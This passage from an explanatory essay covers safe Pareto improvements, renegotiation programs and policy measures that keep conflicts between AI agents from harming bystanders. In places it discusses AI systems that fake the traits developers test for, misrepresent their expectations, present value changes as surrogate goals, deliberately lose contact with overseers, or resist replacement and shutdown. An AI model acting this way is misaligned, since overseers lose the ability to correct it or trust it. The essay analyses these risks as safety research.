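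*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies this to a version of Chicken in which Player 2 can also concede.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Player 2 always does better by swerving than by conceding, so it would never concede by default. But a concession gives the two players a total of 8, while no other outcome gives them more than 6. If Player 1 compensates Player 2 for conceding, both can gain. The next table shows what the players promise to do after each announcement.

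| Announcements | Payoffs by default | New payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "Dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve |
| Only Player 1 "Dare" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 3 |
| Only Player 2 "Dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 5 |
| Both "Swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays it 4 |

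If the players really dare with probability *x*, each gets −9 with that probability and 3 otherwise. The average payoff is −9*x* + 3 × (1 − *x*), or 3 − 12*x*, which is −2 when *x* is 5/12, the probability in the first row.

Each payoff *v* has become 0.5*v* + 2.5, halfway between *v* and 5. Because every payoff changes by the same formula, the new game is isomorphic to the original game, which had no concession. For example, suppose a player thinks the other will dare with probability *p*. In the original game, the player's average payoff is 5 − 14*p* from daring and 3 − 2*p* from swerving, so daring is better when *p* is below 1/6. In the new game, the averages are 5 − 7*p* and 4 − *p*, and the threshold is again 1/6.

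Improving only the clash payoff would make the players more willing to dare. If each player lost 2 instead of 9 in a clash and the other payoffs stayed the same, daring would be better whenever *p* was below 2/5. Raising the other payoffs in proportion removes this extra incentive.

### Burning money, making payments and selling bets

Some games have no improvement of this kind unless the players can promise more. Sauerberg and Oesterheld examine three further abilities: destroying some of one's own payoff, paying the other player, and trading with an outsider.

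Destroying value can sometimes make an SPI possible. In one of their games, Player 1's payoffs can rise only if Player 2's stay the same, because any other change would disturb the incentives. One outcome, worth 4 to Player 1 and 0 to Player 2, has to become worth 5 and 0. The players can do this by choosing a different outcome worth 5 to each, after which Player 2 destroys its 5. Player 2 ends up no better or worse off than by default. If a two-player game has no SPI using an ordinary token game, but destroying value makes one possible, only one of the players can benefit.

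Payments help much more, because they can produce an SPI even when the players have no dominated actions like the concession, as long as some outcomes give the players less in total than others. But payments do not always work. If Player 2 in the example could not concede, every outcome except the clash would already give the players 6 in total, the most they could get, and no system of payments between them would be an SPI.

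An outsider can help even then. The players sell the outsider a contract that pays 24 if both announce "Dare" and nothing otherwise. If both announce it, they actually swerve, which gives them 3 each, and each pays the outsider 12. That leaves each with −9, the same as if they had clashed, so their incentives have not changed. But they keep whatever the outsider paid for the contract. If each player dares one time in six, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, the contract pays out one time in 36 and is worth 24/36, or 2/3. At that price, each player gains 1/3, and their average total rises from 5⅓ to 6.

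The outsider is making an ordinary bet, which may lose. The scheme also has three conditions. First, the players must not commit to a strategy before the sale, or they could raise the price by making a clash more likely. Second, the outsider must have no influence on how they play. Third, the players must not learn the price until after they have played, in case it affects their beliefs about each other. The second condition is demanding, because anyone who holds the contract has a reason to provoke a clash. In a variant without an outsider, two pairs of players in separate disputes exchange contracts instead of selling them.

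Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player, to find out how often these methods work. The table gives the share of games in which each method produced an SPI, and the share in which both players had something to gain. Changed instructions are the method used for the desert.

| Method | Games with an SPI | Games where both can gain |
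|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on one fixed outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Changed instructions | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Changed instructions with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8% |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 8% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Token games with payments do far better than the rest, but most of that advantage comes from games in which only one player gains. The other player has no reason to object, but also none to make an effort. The researchers also assume that players can pay each other any amount without loss, which may be unrealistic for a party that has just lost a major dispute. The percentages come from random tables of numbers rather than real disputes, so they are better for comparing the methods than for predicting how often AIs could use one.

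### Programs that renegotiate

The parties can also leave the game as it is and change the programs that play it. In the version studied by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, each party starts with its *default program*, the one it would have used anyway, and puts it inside a *renegotiation program* that works like this:

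```
Read the other party's program.
If it is not a renegotiation program:
    do what my default program would do.
If it is:
    work out what our default programs would do to each other.
    If we both propose the same Pareto improvement on that result:
        carry out the improvement.
    Otherwise:
        do what my default program would have done.
```

Suppose Alice's and Bob's default programs both lock in 60, and both parties propose a coin toss as the alternative to fighting. Each then gets 50 on average instead of 30. If Bob's default program locks in 40 instead, Alice gets 60 and Bob gets 40, as before. Bob can see from Alice's code that her demand does not depend on whether he is willing to renegotiate, so he no longer has his earlier reason for refusing the coin toss.

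DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each party does at least as well by its own estimate if it uses a renegotiation program. They do not assume that the parties predict each other correctly or reach a Nash equilibrium. If the other party won't renegotiate, or proposes a different improvement, the default result stands. If the proposals match, both parties are at least as well off as they would have been by default. So being willing to renegotiate never leaves a party worse off, as long as the other party doesn't treat it worse for being willing. The researchers also assume that a party which expects to do equally well either way will choose to renegotiate.

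The parties must still make matching proposals. Alice might propose a coin toss while Bob proposes a 40–60 split in his favour. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of results it would accept. That set can depend on the other program's set. If the two sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance selects a result from the overlap.

They then prove that the parties have reason to accept sets that guarantee each of them at least the worst payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one on which no Pareto improvement is possible. In the 60/40 game, that minimum is 40. After a clash, Alice can safely add to her set every result that gives Bob exactly 40 and gives her at least 40. This doesn't encourage Bob to bargain harder, because he could have had 40 by giving in. Bob can likewise add the results that give Alice exactly 40 and give him at least 40. The two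 sets overlap at 40 each, so neither party ends up with 30.

The theorem does not guarantee the parties the 50 each that they could get from a coin toss. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that when the parties' interests partly conflict, there are always beliefs that would lead them to do no better than the guaranteed minimum. That minimum can be very low. If one of the possible agreements gave Alice everything and Bob nothing, his minimum would be 0, and the theorem would not rule out a fight worth 30 to him. It rules out conflicts that are worse for a party than complete surrender, such as wars that destroy everything, but many wars that would devastate a city would still be possible.

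### What the proof assumes

The parties in the model can read each other's code exactly, know each other's payoffs and choose their programs simultaneously. They are also certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to examine several of these assumptions more closely. Its unpublished work suggests that the main argument may still hold if the parties don't choose simultaneously, but the center has not yet checked this precisely.

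The assumption about punishment matters because a guaranteed minimum can encourage higher demands. If Alice promises Bob at least 40 after any clash, he gets 40 whether they clash or he gives in, so he may as well demand 60. She can prevent this by offering the minimum only if he would have made the same demand without it, so that raising his demand because of the offer disqualifies him. According to the Center, however, the published program for renegotiating with sets makes the offer unconditionally, so it invites exploitation and needs reworking.

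Suppose Alice locks in 60 and offers the minimum. If Bob would have demanded 60 anyway, she gets 40 instead of 30 and gains 10. If he would have demanded 40 but her offer leads him to demand 60, she gets 40 instead of 60 and loses 20. The offer is therefore worth making if the chance that it leads him to raise his demand is less than half the chance that he would have demanded 60 anyway. The theorem assumes she is certain that he won't exploit the offer, but she only needs enough confidence to meet this condition.

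Bob might also respond to a rough impression of Alice rather than to the details of her code. If he demanded more from anyone who used renegotiation, the conditions she placed on it would not protect her. To apply those conditions, she also has to know what his program would have done if she had been unwilling to renegotiate. The Center is considering whether surrogate goals could avoid this difficulty. If Bob gave his AI a surrogate goal and left all the bargaining to it, Alice might only have to verify that the AI's goals had changed.

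### Choosing between improvements

Alice wants to replace a fight with the split that gives her 70 and Bob 30, the least he would accept, and Bob wants the reverse split. If each insists on a different replacement, they are bargaining again, and if they fail to agree, the original fight happens. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the *SPI selection problem*. The guaranteed minimum solves part of it, because the parties can secure that much without agreeing on anything better.

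Sauerberg and Oesterheld used their random games to compare how often players prefer different SPIs under different methods. In token games with payments where both players could gain, they preferred different SPIs about 63% of the time. With changed instructions and no payments, they did so only about 3% of the time. Payments create more opportunities to gain but also more ways to divide the gains, so the method that most often offers an SPI is also more likely to cause disagreement over which one to use. The comparison assumes that both players know what each SPI is worth to the other. In practice, each could misrepresent its expectations to get an SPI it prefers.

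### Higher demands before the agreement

Even if an SPI doesn't itself change the parties' demands, expecting one can lead them to demand more beforehand, as with surrogate goals. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that any opponent will lock in a demand for 60, and a fight would leave her with 30. If every clash led to a fight, demanding 60 would give her 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 60 = 36 on average, so she would settle for 40. But suppose she expects nine in ten opponents to accept a coin toss after a clash, which would give her 50 on average. A clash is then worth 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 30 = 48 to her, and demanding 60 gives her 0.8 × 48 + 0.2 × 60 = 50.4, so she locks in 60. If she meets the one opponent in ten who won't toss a coin, there is an 80% chance of a fight that she would have avoided by settling for 40.

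The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two conditions that might rule this out. Alice satisfies *participation independence* if her demand is the same whether or not Bob takes part in the SPI. She satisfies *foreknowledge independence* if knowing beforehand that Bob would not take part would not have changed her demand. In the example, she satisfies participation independence because she locks in 60 against everyone, but she violates foreknowledge independence because she would have demanded 40 if she had known that Bob would refuse the coin toss.

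Participation independence is enough to assure Bob that taking part does not weaken his position, and DiGiovanni and colleagues use this condition in their results. Foreknowledge independence would also protect parties who refuse to take part and anyone harmed when Alice fights them. This stricter condition may be harder to satisfy, because developers would have to plan carefully which decisions their AI makes before it knows that an SPI is available. The Center calls its definitions provisional.

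### Better than what?

The appendix to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* explains a gap that Oesterheld has pointed out in the original justification for SPIs. In the desert example, the new instructions are better for both countries than telling the commissions to play the real game as well as they can. But the parliaments have other options, and Aliceland could order its commission to raise an army and demand the desert whatever happens. If Bobbesia's commission saw this and backed down, Aliceland would get 2. The new instructions might give Aliceland 0, 1 or 2, and the theory doesn't show that it should prefer them to the order. The merchant whose caravan could resist unarmed bandits faced the same kind of choice.

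One way to close the gap is to find a change that makes everyone better off whatever programs they started with, including unconditional orders like Aliceland's. Renegotiation programs are an attempt at this. If Aliceland's default is to demand the desert regardless, it can put that default inside a renegotiation program and lose nothing, provided the assumption about punishment holds. The remaining question is what the parties believe about each other, which is easier to state but still open.

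### What happens to the residents

The payoffs in all these definitions are those of the bargaining parties, so an agreement can be a safe Pareto improvement even if it harms everyone else. The appendix to the Center's agenda has an example in which two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. By default, their demands clash and one AI sets off a doomsday device. After renegotiation, both try to take over by force without using such devices. This outcome is probably better for humans than the doomsday device, but it still leaves them caught in a war between two AIs, and nobody consulted them about it.

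Other agreements would make bystanders worse off than no agreement, as in the following version of Chicken with a concession. Suppose Player 1 is the trading agent, and Player 2 works for a contractor that runs a city's flood forecasts in the same data centre. Daring means insisting on the disputed computing capacity, and swerving means giving way. Conceding means giving way and also handing over the capacity that the forecasts need. The contractor cares only about its profits, so the players' payoffs are the same as before. The residents lose 12 if the agents clash and put the data centre out of use, and 6 if the forecasts stop.

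| Announcements | Change for each player | Residents by default | Residents under the SPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "Dare" | +7, +7 | −12 | −5 |
| Only Player 1 "Dare" | 0, +2 | 0 | −6 |
| Only Player 2 "Dare" | +2, 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Both "Swerve" | +1, +1 | 0 | −6 |

Under the agreement, neither player is worse off in any row, and at least one gains in each. But the residents lose their flood forecasts in three of the four rows. If each player dares one time in six, the residents' average loss rises from about 0.3 to about 6. The players together gain only 2.3, so the agreement does more harm than good overall.

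The SPI benefits the players by letting them share the proceeds of an action that neither would have chosen without a side payment. The same arrangement can endanger residents who were safe only because nobody had a reason to harm them.

To protect the residents, the agreement must also leave them no worse off in any outcome than they would have been by default. The theory allows for this condition. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers someone who decides which game others will play, and defines a *safe improvement* for any way of ranking the outcomes. A regulator, for example, could rank one outcome above another only if the players and the residents all do at least as well in it. The residents' payoffs would not have to change in proportion like the players', because the residents make no choices in the game and so have no incentives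 to preserve.

In the example, this condition rules out the concession. Without the concession, payments between the players can't produce an SPI, but selling a contract to an outsider still can. Each player then gains about 0.3, and the residents lose nothing in any row, because the agents swerve whenever they would have clashed. The outsider must also be unable to harm the residents, or the problem moves to someone else.

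Sometimes the players could protect the residents without lowering their own payoffs. After two announcements of "Dare", the players need to end up with −2 each, which they achieve by actually clashing with probability 5/12. They could get the same payoffs by both swerving and then burning 5 units of their own money. The residents' average loss in that row would fall from 5 to 0. The players have no reason to prefer either method, so a rule requiring the harmless one should meet little resistance.

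A rule against the concession would meet more resistance. If each player dares one time in six, each gets about 3.8 on average from the SPI that stops the forecasts and 3 from the one that spares the residents. They will choose the harmful version unless someone makes them pay for the damage or at least one of them cares about it. If Player 2 counted a third of the residents' loss as its own, the concession would be worth 8 − 2 = 6 to the players in total. They can get at least as much by swerving, so they would have no reason to use the concession. If Player 2 gave the residents' loss less weight, the players would still gain from the concession.

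Whoever enforces the condition also needs to know how the residents would fare in every outcome, including those that would never occur by default. The players have studied those outcomes because they hope to profit from them, but the residents may not know about them.

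## What else could developers and governments do?

Developers might not need special tools such as surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements if their AI is *intent-aligned*, meaning that it reliably tries to do what its principal wants. Such an AI seems unlikely to start a war that its principal doesn't want. Most work on AI safety aims at something like intent alignment.

### Is alignment enough?

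Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk think that intent-aligned AIs could still fight wars that none of their principals would have endorsed after careful thought at the time of deployment. For this to happen, an AI would have to lack some skill needed to avoid the conflict or misunderstand what its principal wants, and consulting the principal would have to fail to correct the mistake.

Suppose the relief organisation has told its agent to protect the city and stand up to bullies. The agent might wrongly conclude that the staff would rather risk a flood than give up another 20% of the data centre. It might also misjudge how they would want it to handle a hard bargaining problem, for instance whether to commit itself before studying the alternatives. The staff could correct the agent if it asked, but a storm might have cut off communications, or they might rely so heavily on its advice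 that their answer repeated its mistake. They might also have approved, months earlier, a design that left the agent unable to make credible promises.

*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that AIs aligned with people whose aims conflict will have conflicting aims too, and will act on them too quickly for human procedures to settle the disputes. It also argues that no AI could settle them, because one side would not accept its authority. That seems too strong, since two parties could agree beforehand on an AI arbitrator that both trust.

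The opposing view is that an aligned AI would check with its principal before doing anything irreversible, and that an AI able to wage war should be able to find a way to avoid one. The Center agrees that consultation would often help. It disagrees mainly about timing, because an AI may be able to start a disastrous conflict before it is good at avoiding one and before anyone can answer its questions.

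Aligning an AI agent with its principal also protects bystanders only as far as the principal cares about them. If a ruthless trading firm's agent threatens to shut down a city's flood pumps, it may be doing exactly what the firm wants.

### Training against spite

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. This includes vengefulness and hostility to a particular group, but not punishment that an agent uses only as a deterrent. Spite narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting, as in the earlier dispute over a prize.

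It also lowers the cost of threatening bystanders. Suppose Alice gets four cents' worth of enjoyment from each dollar the residents lose. Pressing the button then costs her the equivalent of $100 instead of $500, and she gains on average from making the threat if Bob's agent is more than about 9% likely to give in, instead of 33%. At six cents, she would gain from pressing the button even if nobody had refused her. Her threat would be credible without any commitment, but Bob's agent would have little reason to think that paying her would save the town.

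Developers could make an AI spiteful by accident. Suppose two versions of an AI compete in a trading game, and the developer keeps whichever finishes ahead. One version can earn 60 while its rival earns 70, or sabotage the rival and earn 50 while the rival earns 30. Sabotage reduces its earnings but puts it ahead, so the developer keeps it. If the developer judged each version by its own earnings instead, sabotage would lower its score.

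Spite could also spread because other agents give way to an opponent that seems to enjoy fighting, or because a model imitates people who take revenge even when it hurts them. In some training environments, agents might cooperate only because each would punish a betrayal forever. Since no agent then betrays another, the punishment never happens and training never corrects its harshness.

Macé and colleagues suggest judging agents by their absolute results, rewarding them for helping others, replacing some zero-sum games (contests in which one side can gain only what the other loses), and removing spiteful examples from the training data. Developers could also search for situations that provoke spiteful behaviour and penalise it. But developers will sometimes want an AI to punish uncooperative behaviour, and they don't yet have a good test for distinguishing such punishment from spite.

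An AI that seems less spiteful may also get worse offers. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because other agents may not know about the change or may already have made commitments. They think the intervention is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

They expect it to matter most if alignment fails, but they are not confident that it would work then. Habits that a model picks up early in training might develop into a lasting goal, after which the model behaves well mainly to protect that goal. Developers would then have to predict both the early habits and the resulting goal. If early habits don't last, a less spiteful training objective could still help, but only if the model adopts something like that objective instead of pretending to. The evidence so far is theory and comparisons with human behaviour, and it doesn't include a demonstration that changing training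 prevents spite in an AI that later becomes misaligned.

### Auditing

Training cannot remove the private information that makes some fights look worthwhile. AIs might solve this problem by inspecting each other, as described earlier, but their principals and governments would also need a way to check what the AIs found.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. A rival would have to verify that the American systems it knows about are unable or unwilling to do so, and that no others exist. Ruling out hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of computing capacity across the country. Anyone with access to a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests. Inspectors would therefore have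 to confirm that nobody had altered the model since they examined it.

Arms control provides a precedent. The SALT and START treaties limited nuclear arsenals and relied on satellites and on-site inspections to check compliance. But a missile silo is much easier to detect than a change in a model's weights, and AI developers have commercial and military reasons to keep their methods secret.

Auditing can also help people who make threats. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency can make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive. If an auditor certified that Alice's device really would press the button, her threat would be more credible. An auditing service could certify promises to keep a bargain and refuse to certify threats, but refusing wouldn't help if targets could read the code themselves. Auditing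 protects the town if it prevents a fight that would have spilled over, but a threat against the town can work even when neither side has secrets.

### Delaying irreversible commitments

Developers could forbid an AI from making irreversible commitments until it has considered the alternatives and, where possible, consulted its principal. This could make commitment races and clashing demands less likely. It could also protect bystanders, because a threat that would cost Alice money to carry out is hard to believe if she hasn't committed to it.

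If Alice's developer imposes a delay and Bob's doesn't, Bob's agent can lock in a high demand first and leave Alice's to adapt, so rival developers would ideally adopt the rule together. Even then, waiting can rule out some peaceful arrangements. DiGiovanni notes that if safe Pareto improvements turn out to be harder to agree on once one party has moved, an agent that commits too late could lose the opportunity.

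Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates the downside of delay with an imagined deal between the United States and China. Each controls 10 units of resources and has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each side values resources by order of magnitude, so going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 10,000. The gamble is therefore only as good for each side as a guaranteed 100 units, while an agreement to split the resources evenly would give each 5,000.

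If both sides later learn that the United States has a 95% chance of winning, the gamble is as good to it as a guaranteed 6,300 units or so. It would then refuse an even split but might still accept one that favoured it. Forethought calculates that both sides would accept an even split only while each has between about an 8% and a 92% chance of winning.

The two sides would still need a way to enforce the agreement, and a rash agreement could do lasting damage. Forethought suggests expiry dates and conditions that would void an agreement. The example is a reason to set different rules for different commitments, so that an AI has to wait before making a binding threat but not before signing an agreement to share. Such an agreement wouldn't automatically protect anyone else. Forethought's basic case for early deals assumes that they don't hurt outsiders, and somebody would have to check that.

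### Keeping safe Pareto improvements available

A safety rule can also make a later safe Pareto improvement (SPI) impossible. In DiGiovanni's example, developers worry about misalignment, so they strictly forbid their AI from changing its values without human approval. A war between AIs then wipes out humanity. The AI could still benefit from a surrogate goal, but no humans are left to approve one.

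DiGiovanni suggests an exception for cases where the change is a surrogate goal and the AI cannot check with humans. This exception would help bystanders more in a less extreme emergency. If a storm cut the relief agent off from its staff, for example, the exception would let it adopt a surrogate goal before the trading agent threatened the flood pumps.

DiGiovanni thinks such an exception would add very little risk of misalignment. But an AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons could describe the change as a surrogate goal, or deliberately lose contact with its overseers. The exception could also come too late if the AI had already made other bargaining commitments. It would be safer for the developer to examine the surrogate goal beforehand and specify exactly when the AI may adopt it.

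The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda has three parts. The first is the model testing described earlier, which also covers failures to suggest an SPI when one would clearly help. The tests would start with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives guidance for the early stages.

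The second part is research on what could rule out SPIs. It might produce a checklist for developers and AIs to consult before they commit to anything. The Center also plans to write a pitch for technical staff at AI companies to keep SPIs available where this takes little effort. One very simple measure would be to include good explanations of SPIs in training data. The third part is to prepare for AI systems to do more of the research.

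In April 2026, the pitch was still a plan, so it is not evidence that any company has adopted such a measure in a published policy or in a *model specification*, the document that sets out how a developer intends its AI to behave.

Keeping an SPI available preserves the bargainers' options, but it helps bystanders only if the SPI the bargainers eventually choose protects bystanders. The earlier example of the flood forecasts shows that some SPIs endanger them instead.

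### Backup plans for misaligned AIs

Developers who can't make an AI safe might still be able to influence what kind of unsafe AI it becomes. In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden suggests that some traits would be better than others, including a lack of spite, some concern for what humans want, and *diminishing returns* to resources, which means that the more an AI has, the less it values each extra unit.

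Diminishing returns to resources could make an AI more cautious. Suppose that in the 60/40 game a clash leaves each side with 1 unit instead of 30. An AI that values every unit equally will lock in a demand for 60 if it thinks the chance of a clash is below about 34%. An AI that cares about the order of magnitude of its resources will do so only if it thinks the chance is below about 10%. But the more cautious AI would be easier to exploit, because it would give in to threats that a bolder AI would refuse.

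A misaligned AI with some concern for humans might leave people a small part of the universe. Finnveden points out that the AI would give up very little by doing this, since the solar system is a tiny fraction of the resources within reach. But this concern would also let others extort the AI by threatening people, just as Bob's agent could be extorted because it cared about the town. Concern for humans therefore works best alongside some defence against extortion.

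Finnveden proposes varying the training data, the training method and the prompts, and measuring how a model's tendencies change, to learn which traits developers can influence. Perez and colleagues had earlier measured how some tendencies vary with a model's size and with training on human feedback. But a trait that shows up in tests may not persist in a strange future situation where humans have lost control. Finnveden thinks further training on examples of good behaviour may produce a shallow change that works only in the cases developers can test.

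As a last resort, developers could train several models under different conditions and deploy the one with the best traits. He expects this would often fail, for instance because the models might realise which traits the developers were looking for and fake them.

### Restraint between states

Governments might attack a rival because they fear what it will do once it has more powerful AI. Patell and Guest propose that the United States reduce this fear by giving other countries credible reason to believe it would not use such AI to threaten their survival. This proposal addresses the same commitment problem that led Bob to attack Alice while she was still growing stronger.

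The promise is hard to make credible because an aggressive state would make it too. Such a state could spend money to look peaceful, wait until nobody could resist it, and then attack. The money would already be gone, so it would not affect the state's decision to attack. A deposit that the state loses only if it breaks its promise is more useful, but it has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from attacking. If Aliceland could gain 100 by crushing Bobbesia, a deposit of 30 would not stop it.

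Patell and Guest are more optimistic about cases where rivals are uncertain. A rival may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use that advantage to destroy anybody. Suppose the rival thinks each of these is 50% likely if the previous ones are true. It then estimates a 12.5% chance of destruction. If its threshold for attacking is 10%, the United States only has to persuade it that the last probability is 35%, which lowers the total to about 8.8%.

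The proposed measures include diplomacy and checks on who can use powerful systems. Patell and Guest also suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications. This would be a useful signal even if the government could get around it. A reliable guarantee would be much harder, because AIs would have to refuse to help build successors without the same restriction, as well as weapons. The technology needed to lock in respect for sovereignty could also lock in badly chosen or malicious principles.

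Most of the support for these measures comes from theory and past relations between states. Patell and Guest cite one survey experiment, by Takei (2025), which found that reassurances can be more credible when breaking a promise would be politically damaging. Preventing a war would spare many civilians, but a state could keep its promise not to threaten another country's survival and still let its AIs threaten a single town.

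### Law and joint punishment

Laws could also give humans and AIs more to gain from peace. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. At present, if a company's AI has goals that overlap 40% with its own, for example, the company would prefer to replace it with one whose goals overlap 80%. The AI therefore has reason to resist, which gives the company more reason to shut it down. In the paper's game-theoretic model, each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off at peace.

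Courts could enforce many small contracts between humans and AIs, such as an exchange of computing capacity for medical research. The expected profits from future trade would then give both sides a reason to keep the peace, as long as humans still had something to offer. Courts could not enforce a contract in which the two sides promised not to destroy each other, because a breach might leave nobody to bring a lawsuit.

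Salib and Goldstein's proposal concerns conflict between humans and AIs, not between two AIs. It matters to bystanders mainly because an AI that owns property has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein argue that legal penalties would do little to deter an AI that already expects its owner to shut it down. If the AI could own property, a court might order it to compensate the residents of a town it had harmed. But property would also give AIs more resources to fight with.

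Governments and other powerful parties could also agree to punish anyone who threatens civilians. In the earlier example, five agents each made Alice lose $500 only if she carried out her threat, so she lost nothing if the threat succeeded.

The five could instead punish her for making the threat, whether or not she carries it out. A successful threat would bring her $1,000 but cost her $2,500 if they discovered it. If the chance of discovery were above 40%, she would lose money on average, even if Bob's agent were certain to give in. But once they had punished her, the penalty would give her no reason to spare the town, so they would need to reserve a further penalty for carrying out the threat.

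The main difficulty would be discovering the threat, because Alice could demand that Bob's agent keep it secret, and an agent that had just given in to protect the town would have good reason to obey. The five would also need a shared fund or an authority with a duty to act, so that they didn't each leave the punishment to the others. They could also punish the wrong party and start the conflict they were trying to prevent, particularly if they disagreed about what counts as a threat.

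### How the measures compare

Joint punishment is the only one of these measures that acts specifically on threats against bystanders, but it also depends on the most cooperation.

| Measure | Cause of harm | Who must adopt it | Evidence | How it could backfire | Does it protect bystanders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training against spite | Preference for conflict | Developers | Theory, comparisons with humans | AI gets worse offers | Yes, if it makes harming them less attractive |
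| Auditing | Private information | Bargainers, developers and governments | Arms control | Makes threats more credible | Only from fights it prevents |
| Delaying irreversible commitments | Commitment races | Rival developers | Bargaining models | A rival commits first, or a peaceful deal is lost | Partly, by making threats harder to believe |
| Keeping SPIs available | Rules or commitments that block SPIs | Developers | Theory, with tests at an early stage | Loophole for changing an AI's values | Only if the chosen SPI does |
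| Shaping misaligned AIs | Spite, indifference and appetite for risk | Developers | Tests of current models' traits, but not of lasting effects | Slight concern makes people leverage | Possibly |
| Restraint between states | Fear of a rival's growing power | Governments, with developers' help | Theory, history and a survey experiment | Locks in bad principles | From war, but not from smaller threats |
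| Legal rights for AIs | Lack of enforceable bargains | Legislatures and courts | Game-theoretic model, experience of trade | Gives AIs more resources to fight with | If victims can claim damages |
| Joint punishment | Threats against civilians | Several powerful parties | Simple calculations | Drives threats into secrecy, or punishes the wrong party | Yes, directly |

### Act now or leave it to more capable AIs?

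People who accept all this may still think the work can wait. Aligned AI assistants might do the research much faster than humans, and DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without any special effort. On this view, developers should focus on making AIs trustworthy and then ask them how to avoid wars.

The Center on Long-Term Risk partly agrees. It prioritizes questions that cannot wait, and it is developing a benchmark to find out which parts of SPI research AI systems can already do. But it sees several reasons to start now. Early AIs or their developers may make irreversible mistakes before good assistants exist, and AIs may become misaligned before they can help. AIs also may not correct every bad starting point as they become more intelligent. DiGiovanni cites an argument that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting, so later AIs' willingness to use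 SPIs could depend on the attitudes of earlier AIs and the people who built them.

How much this work could achieve depends on how often advanced AIs would fail to use SPIs without it. Suppose, for illustration, that they would use SPIs in 90% of serious disputes anyway, and that work done now could prevent half of the remaining failures. The work would then change the result in one serious dispute out of 20. If AIs would use SPIs 99% of the time anyway, the benefit would be a tenth as large. Someone who thinks a single dispute could cause enormous suffering might still consider that worthwhile.

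The case for acting now is therefore strongest for measures that take few resources but would be hard to introduce later. A developer can stop rewarding an AI for beating its rivals, or check whether a ban on changing values needs an exception, without knowing how likely war is. Changes to training that take many resources need better evidence, and the Center does not plan to ask for them at this stage.

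Some of that evidence could come from ordinary AI research. Macé and colleagues say they would give work on spite more weight if developers seemed likely to train AIs in environments that select for spite, and less if researchers found that habits learned early in training have no predictable effect on an AI's final goals.
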